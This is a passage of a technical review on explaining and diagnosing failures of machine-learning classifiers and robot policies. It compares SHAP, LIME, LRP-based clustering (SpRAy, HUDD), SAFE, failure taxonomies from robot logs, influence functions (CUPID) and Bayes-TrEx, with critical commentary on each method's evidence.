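Two later papers from the group give an idea of how much accuracy could be gained or lost. In *Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree and a random forest, which averages the outputs of 300 trees. In *Enhancing Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction Using A Pre-hoc Explainability Framework*, Acun, Ashary and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression and a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of measurements.

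| Study | Model | Readable by design | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Analysis* | Decision tree | Yes | 0.852 |
| *Comparative Analysis* | Random forest | No | 0.871 |
| Acun and colleagues | Logistic regression | Yes | 0.808 |
| Acun and colleagues | Factorization machine | No | 0.834 |

Scores are comparable only within each study, because the two teams prepared the data differently. *Comparative Analysis*, for example, excluded joint positions because they depend on the object's shape, leaving 18 measurements. In both studies, the readable model scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the less readable alternative. This decision tree is only partly readable, because it was eight levels deep and could have up to 256 endings. A person can follow one prediction through eight questions but would struggle to keep the whole tree in mind.

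*Comparative Analysis* tested the tree and the forest on 54,370 failed grasps and 44,894 stable ones. The tree missed 34% of the failures and the forest missed 33%. The forest caught 861 more failures but raised 215 more false alarms. With either model, a lower alarm threshold would catch more failures and raise more false alarms.

Both models may also look better than they are. *Comparative Analysis* reports 992,641 grasps in the public dataset, whereas Acun and colleagues describe about 54,000 unique data points, possibly because each simulated grasp supplied about 18 rows. If so, and if the team split the rows at random, rows from the same grasp ended up in both the training and test data.

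### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The measurements are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let *N* be the set of all *M* measurements, and let *f*<sub>x</sub>(*S*) be the model's average output when only the measurements in the subset *S* are known to have the values they take in grasp *x*. The Shapley value of measurement *i* is

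φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*<sub>x</sub>(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*<sub>x</sub>(*S*) ]

The right-hand bracket is the change in the output when measurement *i* becomes known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the measurements in *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value of *i* is the average of this change over every order in which the measurements could be revealed.

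A made-up classifier has two inputs, the effort and the position of one joint. It predicts a failure probability of 0.20 with neither input known, 0.60 with only the effort known, 0.30 with only the position known, and 0.80 with both known.

| Order of revealing | Credit to effort | Credit to position |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, then position | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Position, then effort | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
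| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. SHAP values always account for the full change in the prediction, which is a large part of the method's appeal. With 18 measurements, however, the formula sums over 131,072 subsets for each one. Tree SHAP avoids going through them all by using the structure of the trees.

*Comparative Analysis* compared Tree SHAP with two other methods. TreeInterpreter follows a grasp down the tree and assigns each change in the average prediction to the measurement tested at that point. It therefore considers measurements only in the order the tree tests them. If the example above were a tree, TreeInterpreter would give effort 0.40 and position 0.20 if the tree tested effort first, or effort 0.50 and position 0.10 if it tested position first. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works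 without using the tree's structure. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the classifier's outputs, fits a simple linear model to them, and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

### The joints that the scores singled out

*Comparative Analysis* gives an example of a correctly predicted failure in which all three methods identified the effort in joint 1 of fingers 1 and 3 as important, though they disagreed about which finger ranked first. The same two measurements ranked highest overall for both the tree and the forest. The paper finds this consistent with the mechanics of grasping, because the hand uses joint 1 to make first contact with an object.

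The researchers then compared the methods' three top-ranked measurements for every grasp in the test set. One metric was Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For correctly predicted failures, the median tau was 1 for every pair of methods on the decision tree and for Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter on the forest. LIME agreed less with the other two on the forest, where the median was sometimes negative.

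Agreement was much weaker for the failures that the classifiers missed. On the forest, the median agreement between Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter dropped to 0.3, which the paper counts as moderate. But two rankings of the same three items can only score 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and random rankings score 0.33 or more half the time. On the decision tree, the median overlap between the top three measurements from LIME and TreeInterpreter was zero. This is a problem for anticipating failures, because engineers most need to understand the ones that the classifiers miss.

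The methods also differ in speed, which matters less before deployment than during operation. On the forest, TreeInterpreter took 0.002 seconds per grasp, Tree SHAP 0.08 seconds and LIME 4.7 seconds. Explaining all 99,264 test grasps one after another would therefore take a few minutes with TreeInterpreter, about two hours with Tree SHAP and more than five days with LIME.

### Training a predictor to match its explanation

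Acun and colleagues object to any method that explains a model after training. A method such as LIME builds a second model to imitate the first, and nothing in the first model's training ensures that the imitation is good. They also cite research in which adversaries fooled LIME and SHAP. The objection is weaker for Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which use the trees themselves instead of an imitation.

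Their alternative, which they call pre-hoc explainability, starts with the readable model. They train a logistic regression on the grasp data and then train the factorization machine with the loss

*L* = *L*<sub>BCE</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>JS</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub>

*L*<sub>BCE</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and *L*<sub>2</sub> discourages large weights. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are. It is zero when the models agree and about 0.2 when one gives a grasp a 0.9 chance of success and the other gives it 0.3. The setting λ<sub>1</sub> controls how heavily disagreement counts.

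The researchers measured fidelity, by which they mean how well the logistic regression reproduces the factorization machine's predictions, again as an AUROC.

| Model | AUROC for grasp outcome | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 0.808 | – |
| Factorization machine, ordinary training | 0.834 | 0.753 |
| λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.01 | 0.833 | 0.786 |
| λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.05 | 0.824 | 0.872 |
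| λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.956 |

At the highest fidelity, the factorization machine loses 0.022 in accuracy, which Acun and colleagues regard as modest. But that is 85% of its original 0.026 advantage over the logistic regression, so an engineer might as well use the logistic regression, which needs no separate explanation. The middle setting is easier to defend, since it keeps about 60% of the advantage. Even there, the explanation gives each feature a single weight, while the factorization machine's advantage comes from pairs of features. If high effort in one finger is harmful only when another finger is slack, the explanation cannot show it.

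A follow-up, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025), partly addresses this by adjusting the logistic regression to the grasps most similar to the one in question. The adjusted model matched the classifier's output for 92% of the grasps it explained, compared with 70% for LIME. With only three similar grasps to work from, however, its explanations were no more stable than LIME's. Grasps with unusual combinations of readings could well be the ones nobody has thought to test, and the paper warns that few similar grasps may exist for them.

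### Attribution maps for a slipping fingertip

*Explainable Neural Networks for Incipient Slip Sensing in Robot Tactile Learning* (Polak, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, examined slip on a real touch sensor, a soft fingertip with a camera inside. The camera records coloured markers moving as the skin deforms, and a neural network estimates how close the object is to slipping. The network outputs a continuous number, the safety margin (*F*\* − *F*)/*F*\*, so it is not a classifier. Here *F*\* is the largest load that friction can hold and *F* is the actual load. If friction can hold 5 newtons and the object pulls with 4, the margin is 20%.

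Polak trained one network on raw images and another on difference images, made by subtracting the picture taken before contact. On a dry flat object, the difference-image network's typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the raw-image network. When the same object was wet, the errors rose to 20 and 23 points, respectively. Polak judged neither network accurate enough for realistic manipulation.

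To choose an explanation method, Polak ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the output changes. Poly-CAM, which produces sharper maps than Grad-CAM, did best for both networks. Removing the area that Grad-CAM highlighted barely changed the output. Polak cautions that the test suits classifiers better than networks with continuous outputs. For example, deleting every marker from a difference image makes it look as if there is no contact, and the network may then predict a perfectly safe grip.

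The Poly-CAM maps suggested that the networks had learned different methods. The network given difference images relied on two markers, an upper one when the grip was secure and a central one as slip approached. The network given raw images used other markers near the centre and, at some margins, the upper and left image borders. Polak found both patterns broadly consistent with contact mechanics and suggested that the borders might serve as reference points for judging how far the markers had moved. The network might equally have used the borders as a shortcut, and the maps cannot show which explanation is correct.

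The maps also don't explain the bad predictions on the wet object. Polak chose training images for the deletion test and the visual comparison whose predictions were within 3 percentage points of the truth. Comparing the maps of these images with maps of the bad predictions on wet surfaces might have shown what went wrong, and Polak proposes this kind of analysis for future work.

### From an important feature to a cause

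The scores support the claim that effort in joint 1 matters to the classifier, but not that it makes grasps fail. *Comparative Analysis* comes close to claiming the latter when it says that the effort "plays a critical role in grasp failures". Even the claim about the classifier is uncertain when measurements are correlated.

Suppose the efforts in two joints always rise and fall together, and a classifier uses only one of them. Its average output is 0.20, and its output for a certain grasp is 0.80. Knowing either effort reveals the other, so *f*<sub>x</sub> is 0.80 once either is known. By the formula above, each effort receives 0.30, although the classifier uses only one. Tree SHAP commonly estimates its averages from the tree's own branches, where the unused effort does not appear, and would then give the full 0.60 to the effort the tree uses. But a second tree, trained with another random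 seed, may use the other effort instead, which would reverse the ranking. An engineer who sees only one of the trees would suspect the wrong joint half the time.

This could easily happen with the grasp data. The decision tree in *Comparative Analysis* chose each question from four measurements drawn at random from 18, so the most informative one had a 22% chance of being available for the first question. *Comparative Analysis* also notes that a strongly correlated feature can mask another. Acun and colleagues, using the same simulated hand, found that a different measurement ranked highest, the effort in joint 2 of finger 3.

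They also contradict themselves about the direction of the effect. According to their abstract, more effort in that joint contributes to failure, and the follow-up paper repeats this. But according to their results section, more effort raises the model's score, which would mean that it helps, since they code a stable grasp as 1. An engineer who wanted to act on the finding would need to know whether to increase or reduce the torque, which an importance ranking without signs would not show.

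Tree SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME all explained the same classifiers, so their agreement can show at most what those classifiers used. If the classifiers learned a misleading pattern from the training data, three faithful methods will all show it. The methods also aren't fully independent, since Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter both use the averages stored in the tree.

The data also contain regularities that come from the simulator. *Comparative Analysis* lists its simplifications as idealised contacts, simplified friction and sensors without noise, and slip depends heavily on friction. The paper says that Shadow validated the simulation against its physical robot, and argues that having nearly a million grasps helps make up for the simplifications. More grasps cover more situations, but they all use the same friction model. *Explainability of Soft Robotic Grippers Using Visual Quality Metrics*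 points out that soft hands do not readily supply joint positions, velocities and torques, so some robots could not use these classifiers.

Even a measurement that predicts failure on a physical hand may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. When a ball starts to roll out of the grip, one finger loses contact and its torque drops. A classifier can correctly predict the failure from the low torque, but commanding more torque might only squeeze the ball out faster.

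None of these papers reports reducing grasp failures by using the scores to change a robot's grip or design. Alvanpour and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an explanation could guide a corrective action in the robot's design, but *Comparative Analysis* still listed corrective actions as future work in 2025. A first trial could use the public simulator instead of a physical hand. Someone could raise and lower the torque in joint 1 of finger 3, keep the other commands the same, and check whether the share of failed grasps changes from 55%.

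## How are individual errors grouped into failure modes?

The random forest in *Comparative Analysis* missed about 18,000 grasp failures. An engineer who read one explanation every ten seconds would need 50 hours to read them all, and would then have to remember which ones were alike. Clustering algorithms can put similar explanations, or similar images, into the same group. The engineer then looks at a few examples from each group, works out what they have in common, and judges how likely and how dangerous that condition is.

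### The horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 labelled photographs. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and this classifier is the source of Delzer and Bender's horse example. Both classifiers recognised horses well, but some heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the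 organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked the tags for many years.

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R*<sub>j</sub> among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*<sub>ij</sub>:

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> ( *z*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i′</sub> *z*<sub>i′j</sub> ) *R*<sub>j</sub>

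If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

SpRAy computes such a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, and groups them by spectral clustering. This technique computes eigenvalues from the similarities between heatmaps, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. The horse class had four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing pictures of different shapes puts it in different places. A shortcut whose position varied from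 picture to picture might not form a clear group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from single heatmaps, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. Only after clustering did they see that the neural network had also learned to use the padding in aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

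SpRAy clusters all pictures of a class, including those the classifier gets right. It can therefore expose a shortcut before the shortcut causes any errors, which engineers need when the test data share the training data's bias.

### How HUDD groups errors

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) clusters only the errors. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). Safety standards for road vehicles require such companies to identify the conditions in which a component might be unsafe.

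HUDD starts with the images that a network got wrong on a labelled test set. For each one it computes an LRP heatmap at every layer of the network, not only at the input. It rescales each layer's values to between 0 and 1 and measures the distance between images *a* and *b* at layer *L* as

*d*<sub>L</sub>(*a*, *b*) = √ Σ ( *H*<sub>a</sub> − *H*<sub>b</sub> )²,

where *H*<sub>a</sub> and *H*<sub>b</sub> are the two heatmaps and the sum runs over all their entries. Each image then begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD computes

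*W*<sub>L</sub> = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (*n*<sub>j</sub>/*n*) *D*<sub>j</sub>,

where *k* is the number of clusters, *n*<sub>j</sub>/*n* is the share of the errors in cluster *j*, and *D*<sub>j</sub> is the average distance between two images in it. *W*<sub>L</sub> falls as *k* grows, and HUDD picks the *k* at which the fall levels off. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest *W*<sub>L</sub>.

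The rule may favour small layers simply because their heatmaps have fewer entries. The distance sums over all entries, so it tends to be larger for larger layers. In AlexNet, the design behind five of the six networks in the study, the heatmap has 43,264 entries at the eighth layer and 4,096 at the tenth.

An engineer next looks at a few images from each cluster, perhaps five, and names the likely cause of the errors. One of IEE's classifiers sorts pictures of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the classifier had no class. More training images could help with the boundary cases, but the eyes looking straight ahead require a ninth class.

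To retrain the network, the engineers collect new, unlabelled images, and HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar known error. The number of new images a cluster can take is limited to about 30% of the number of errors in it. From 72,500 new eye images, HUDD selected 1,615. The engineers label only the selected images. HUDD then duplicates some of them until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. Finally, it continues training the network on the old and new images.

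### Did the clusters have common causes?

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, five of which are classifiers. The sixth locates 27 points on a face, but HUDD can still cluster its errors. All six analyse images of drivers, faces or traffic signs, and none was tested in a closed loop.

| Network | Errors on test set | Clusters | Share of errors to inspect at five per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
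| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Face points (not a classifier) | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |

A simulator generated the images for the first four networks, so the researchers knew the exact head angle, eye opening and lighting in each image. If the errors in a cluster have a common cause, some of these parameters should vary less within the cluster than among all errors. In every gaze and head-pose cluster, at least one parameter had half the variance or less. The same was true of 96% of the face-point clusters and 57% of the open-or-closed clusters. Every cluster had some reduction in at least one parameter, but this is weak evidence because random groups of images would often have one too. For the face points, a reduction in any of 54 parameters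 would count.

A cluster passed a stricter test if its shared parameter was one that engineers had listed beforehand as risky and the value was close to where they expected errors. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters (16 elsewhere in the study), 15 of 17 head-pose clusters and 8 of 14 open-or-closed clusters. The clusters that passed show that HUDD can recover causes that engineers already expect. Those that failed may be more interesting, since the two for head pose contained faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images and which nobody had listed as a risk.

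"Visible teeth" is a hypothesis about what caused the network's errors. All the test images for head pose came from a single face model, so the teeth may have coincided with something else about that face. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their equivalent hypothesis by removing the copyright tag. Rendering the same poses with the mouth closed could test this one, but Fahmy and colleagues don't report doing so.

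### Accuracy after retraining

Retraining with the images HUDD selected raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. Most of this gain came from having more data. The researchers also retrained each network in two simpler ways, labelling the same number of new images but choosing them at random. The better of these baselines achieved most of the gain for every network except the one for gaze direction, which both baselines made slightly worse.

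| Network | Before | After HUDD | After best baseline | HUDD's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Face points | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

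Even this advantage may be somewhat overstated. HUDD chose new images for their similarity to errors on the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. The baselines did not use those errors. A test set that played no part in the selection would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Heatmaps compared with general image features

The Luxembourg group later developed SAFE, which groups errors without using the classifier's internals. It runs the misclassified images through a separate network trained on ImageNet and clusters them by the features it extracts, which roughly means grouping images that look alike.

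*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of building such a system, combining 11 ways of describing an image with three options for compressing the descriptions and three clustering algorithms. Two of the 11 descriptions were LRP heatmaps, one from the input and one from the layer that HUDD selects. Two of the six networks tested are not classifiers; one predicts a car's steering angle and one locates other cars.

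To know the right answer in advance, the researchers created failures. They took images that a network had handled correctly and added one of nine causes, including blur, darkness, noise, a hand over the face, sunglasses, or an unfamiliar object on a car seat. They kept the images that now made the network fail and mixed them with its ordinary errors. The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have the same added cause,

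*P*<sub>C</sub> = max<sub>f</sub> ( |*C*<sub>f</sub>| / |*C*| ),

where *C*<sub>f</sub> contains the images in cluster *C* with cause *f*. If 18 of 20 images in a cluster are blurred, its purity is 90%.

Heatmaps produced less pure clusters than general image features. Systems that used an ImageNet network without adapting it to the task had a median purity of 80%. The median was 65% for systems that used heatmaps or an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), and none of these exceeded 70%. The purest clusters, which averaged 94.9%, came from combining the ImageNet network ResNet-50 with UMAP, a compression method, and DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions of points. Adapting the ImageNet networks to the task reduced purity considerably, probably because the images used to adapt them contained none of the added causes.

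Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps work poorly for causes of error that affect the whole image. If two faces are blurred and one also has a shadow over the mouth, the network may respond to different pixels in each, and their heatmaps will end up in different clusters. Several of the nine causes affected the whole image, which favoured methods that compare appearance. None of the nine was a shortcut learned from biased training data, like the copyright tag, and heatmaps might work better for those. The researchers had also dropped HUDD's own clustering algorithm after a preliminary trial, so none of the 99 systems used it.

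The result nevertheless weakens the case for using explanations to group errors. If an engineer only wants a list of conditions in which the classifier fails, the best available method may be one that clusters misclassified images without examining the classifier. The clusters show which of these images look alike, but not whether the classifier relied on what they share.

### Error rates from decision trees

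A list of error clusters also does not show how often the classifier is right under the same conditions. Dark images may dominate a cluster because most test images are dark. Two methods from researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators avoid this problem by using correct outputs as well as errors. Pandora, which Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz introduced in 2018, describes inputs by features that come from people or from the system itself. Barlow, which Sahil Singla, Nushi and colleagues published in 2021, takes its features from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Both methods fit a decision tree that separates errors from correct outputs, so each leaf of the tree gives the error rate under a particular condition.

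In the mat example, such a tree could isolate secure grasps on grey mats, a group with an error rate of 100%, but only if the features included mat colour or something close to it.

### Failure taxonomies from robot logs

A single image often does not show what went wrong when a robot is moving. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) therefore select frames from the recording of each failure. Starting at the moment of failure, their program goes backwards and forwards and keeps only frames that differ clearly from the last one kept. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, then describes the scene and proposes a cause. A language model sorts the proposed causes into named categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list.

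The researchers first tried this on RoboFail, a collection of failed kitchen tasks with 100 simulated videos and 30 from a real robot arm. Experts had already explained each failure and defined eight failure modes. Another language model judged that the proposed cause agreed with the experts' explanation in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. A language model also judged that the final list covered all eight modes. So the categories can be sensible even when many individual explanations are wrong, although having one language model grade another is weaker evidence than having human experts do it.

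The most practical test involved a policy that steered a wheeled robot through simulated offices, rather than a classifier. Its collisions fell into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Training on 40,000 extra samples from places with these features cut the policy's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples from all over the building cut it only to 34%. This supports using the groups to decide where to collect more data. It does not confirm what caused the collisions, because a robot that hits a featureless wall may be misled by something else near such walls.

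The vision-language model analyzes the robot's behavior without access to the policy's internal workings. Its explanation is more like an account of what went wrong than a heatmap of the inputs that influenced the policy, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it can be plausible but incorrect.

This method is meant for failures that have already occurred in use, whereas HUDD and SAFE need only errors on a labelled test set. However, its experiments used recordings from simulation, the demonstrations in RoboFail, and 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, because no public collection of self-driving failures was available. A team could presumably apply the method to failures from its own trials before release.

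### Tracing a policy's failures to its training data

A group of failures may also have a common origin in the training data. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a model with parameters θ, the influence of example *z* on a measure *f* is

Ψ(*z*) = −∇<sub>θ</sub>*f*<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇<sub>θ</sub>ℓ(*z*).

The last factor describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters. The matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, *H*, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The first factor converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in *f*. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

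Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied this to policies that learn from human demonstrations. These policies are not classifiers, and the measure of interest is whether the robot completes its task, which depends on a long series of actions. The researchers let the trained policy run several times and give each run a return *R* of 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration ξ encouraged the actions taken in these runs:

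Ψ(ξ) = E[ (*R*/*T*) Σ Σ ψ ],

where *T* is the length of the run and ψ is the influence of one step of the demonstration on one action of the policy. The sums run over all steps of both. Suppose a demonstration's total influence, after division by *T*, is 0.4 and 0.3 in two failed runs and 0.1 in a successful one. Its score is (−0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = −0.2, so it is a candidate for removal.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and one third showed it being picked up. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers used the scores to choose the training data, new policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 runs.

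In another experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. As a planted shortcut, most of the horizontal demonstrations had a white background. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and it succeeded in 44% of runs. Removing the demonstrations with the worst scores raised the success rate to 84%. A rival method, which trains a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background. The stacked book was present when the robot failed, so a method based only on what failures have in common will easily select it.

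CUPID needs trial runs but no failures from deployment. It used 25 runs per task on the real robot and 100 in simulation. However, the runs must include the relevant condition, and in the recycling task somebody had to think of shifting the weight. CUPID also ranks demonstrations but doesn't name a cause, so a person has to notice that the low-ranked ones share a white background. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work.

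Two papers from 2026 use influence functions mainly to choose training data. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores demonstrations by how much they help on a small set of good examples, so it needs no failures. The uncorrected scores were noisy and favoured redundant data. With corrections, the method outperformed those it was compared with by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. *TUCO* (2026) uses influence functions to select simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones.

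### Causes that form no cluster

Rare causes are the hardest to group. DBSCAN needs a minimum number of neighbouring points to start a cluster and treats isolated points as noise. Attaoui and colleagues varied how often each added cause occurred, and counted a cause as infrequent if it accounted for less than about 18% of the failing images. A cause with that share of road accidents would still be considered fairly common. One of their best systems, which combined the ImageNet network VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, found all the frequent causes but only 85% of the infrequent ones. A system using K-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size, found 34% of the infrequent causes.

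None of these methods can form a cluster for a cause of error that is absent from the data. Clustering the errors of Cruise's collision detector before October 2023 could have revealed the defect only if the data had included a collision with someone low on the ground. HUDD's retraining step also assumes that new images contain the same causes of error in the same proportions as the test set. It fills each cluster with the new images most similar to known errors, so an image that the classifier gets wrong for a new reason may resemble none of them and never reach an engineer for labelling. The program of Gupta and colleagues at least flags recordings that fit no category. For conditions that nobody has recorded, engineers have to search for new inputs that make the classifier fail.

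## How are revealing inputs found when the test set contains few failures?

HUDD and similar methods start from recorded errors, and a good classifier makes few of them. If it is right on 99.5% of 2,000 held-out pictures, an engineer has ten errors to explain, and some of those may be mistakes in the labels. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) examined a handwritten-digit classifier on the 10,000 test pictures of MNIST, a standard collection. In 84 of them, the classifier gave at least 85% confidence to a digit that didn't match the label. The researchers checked all 84 by hand and found that 60 had the wrong label, which left 24 genuine confident errors, with none for two of the ten digits.

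Most explanation methods take an input as given, so Zhou argues that engineers must first choose one carefully. They can choose from existing images. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) selects small sets of training images that should lead a person to predict the same class as the classifier. Such images may convey how a classifier usually behaves, but they can't show situations missing from the collected data. Bayes-TrEx generates new inputs instead.

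### Sampling pictures that produce a chosen output

With Bayes-TrEx, an engineer sets a target for the classifier's output, such as full confidence in one class or 50% confidence in each of two. The method then searches for realistic pictures that produce this output. If the pictures didn't have to be realistic, the search would be easy but uninformative, because small artificial changes to almost any picture can make the classifier produce a chosen output.

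A generator defines what counts as realistic. It turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture *g*(*z*), and each list has a known probability. The generator may be a graphics program or a neural network trained on real pictures. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence for picture *x* and *c* is the target, the ideal samples come from the posterior distribution

p(*x* | *f*(*x*) = *c*) ∝ p(*x*) · p(*f*(*x*) = *c* | *x*).

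The last factor is zero for every picture that misses the target, even narrowly, so a search would have nothing to guide it. Booth and colleagues therefore also accept outputs close to the target and sample from

p(*z* | *u* = *c*) ∝ p(*z*) · exp( −( *f*(*g*(*z*)) − *c* )² / 2σ² ),

where *u* is the classifier's confidence with some imaginary noise added, and σ, the size of the noise, is 0.05.

The samples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk with a rule for accepting steps. The program starts from any picture, changes *z* slightly, and computes the right-hand side of the formula for the old and new pictures. If the new value is higher, the program moves to the new picture. If it is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old, and otherwise stays. In the long run, the walk spends time on each picture in proportion to the formula's value.

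Suppose the target is full confidence and the walk is at a picture with confidence 0.95. The walk accepts an equally realistic picture with confidence 0.90 about 22% of the time. If the new picture is instead five times as likely under the generator as the current one, the walk always accepts it. The samples are therefore a compromise between matching the target confidence and being realistic.

Suppose an engineer trains a generator only on pictures of secure grasps, about 2% of which were on grey mats, and then asks it for pictures that the classifier confidently labels as slipping. If grey mats appear in about 2% of the generator's ordinary output, nearly every picture it produces for this request will show a secure grasp on a grey mat. The engineer could then notice the mats without having suspected them.

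### Confident errors and unfamiliar objects

Booth and colleagues also left a class out of the generator. For CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, they removed all cubes from the generator and searched for scenes that a published classifier confidently classified as containing one cube. Every such scene is an error because the generator produces no cubes, so nobody has to label it. The classifier's average confidence on these scenes was 93%. In similar searches, it was 97% for one cylinder and 84% for one sphere.

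The search also produced scenes that the classifier wrongly labeled as containing two cylinders, an error it never made with high confidence on 15,000 test images. But its confidence on these scenes averaged only 55%, so many fell short of the target confidence.

On MNIST, the classifier confidently classified some thin 8s as 1s, and some 6s and 9s as 4s. A person might make the same mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it classified chunky shoes as bags, which is harder to anticipate. The search for pictures wrongly classified as trousers failed.

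Unfamiliar objects matter at least as much for a robot. When the researchers replaced the cubes in CLEVR with cones, which the classifier had never seen, they found scenes that it classified, with an average confidence of 98%, as containing one cube. They also trained a clothing classifier on five classes and generated pictures from the other five. It confidently classified some bags as sandals, shirts or ankle boots. An ordinary test set for the five training classes would have contained no bags.

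Bayes-TrEx can also find inputs near the boundaries between classes. The MNIST test set contained 12 pictures on which the classifier split its confidence between two digits, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 pairs with a generator that makes slightly blurry pictures, but rarely found any with one that makes sharper pictures. To check whether the search was at fault, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to split its confidence between neighbouring digits. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs they tried, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely split its confidence on sharp pictures. When a search finds nothing, it is sensible to test it on a case where examples are known to exist.

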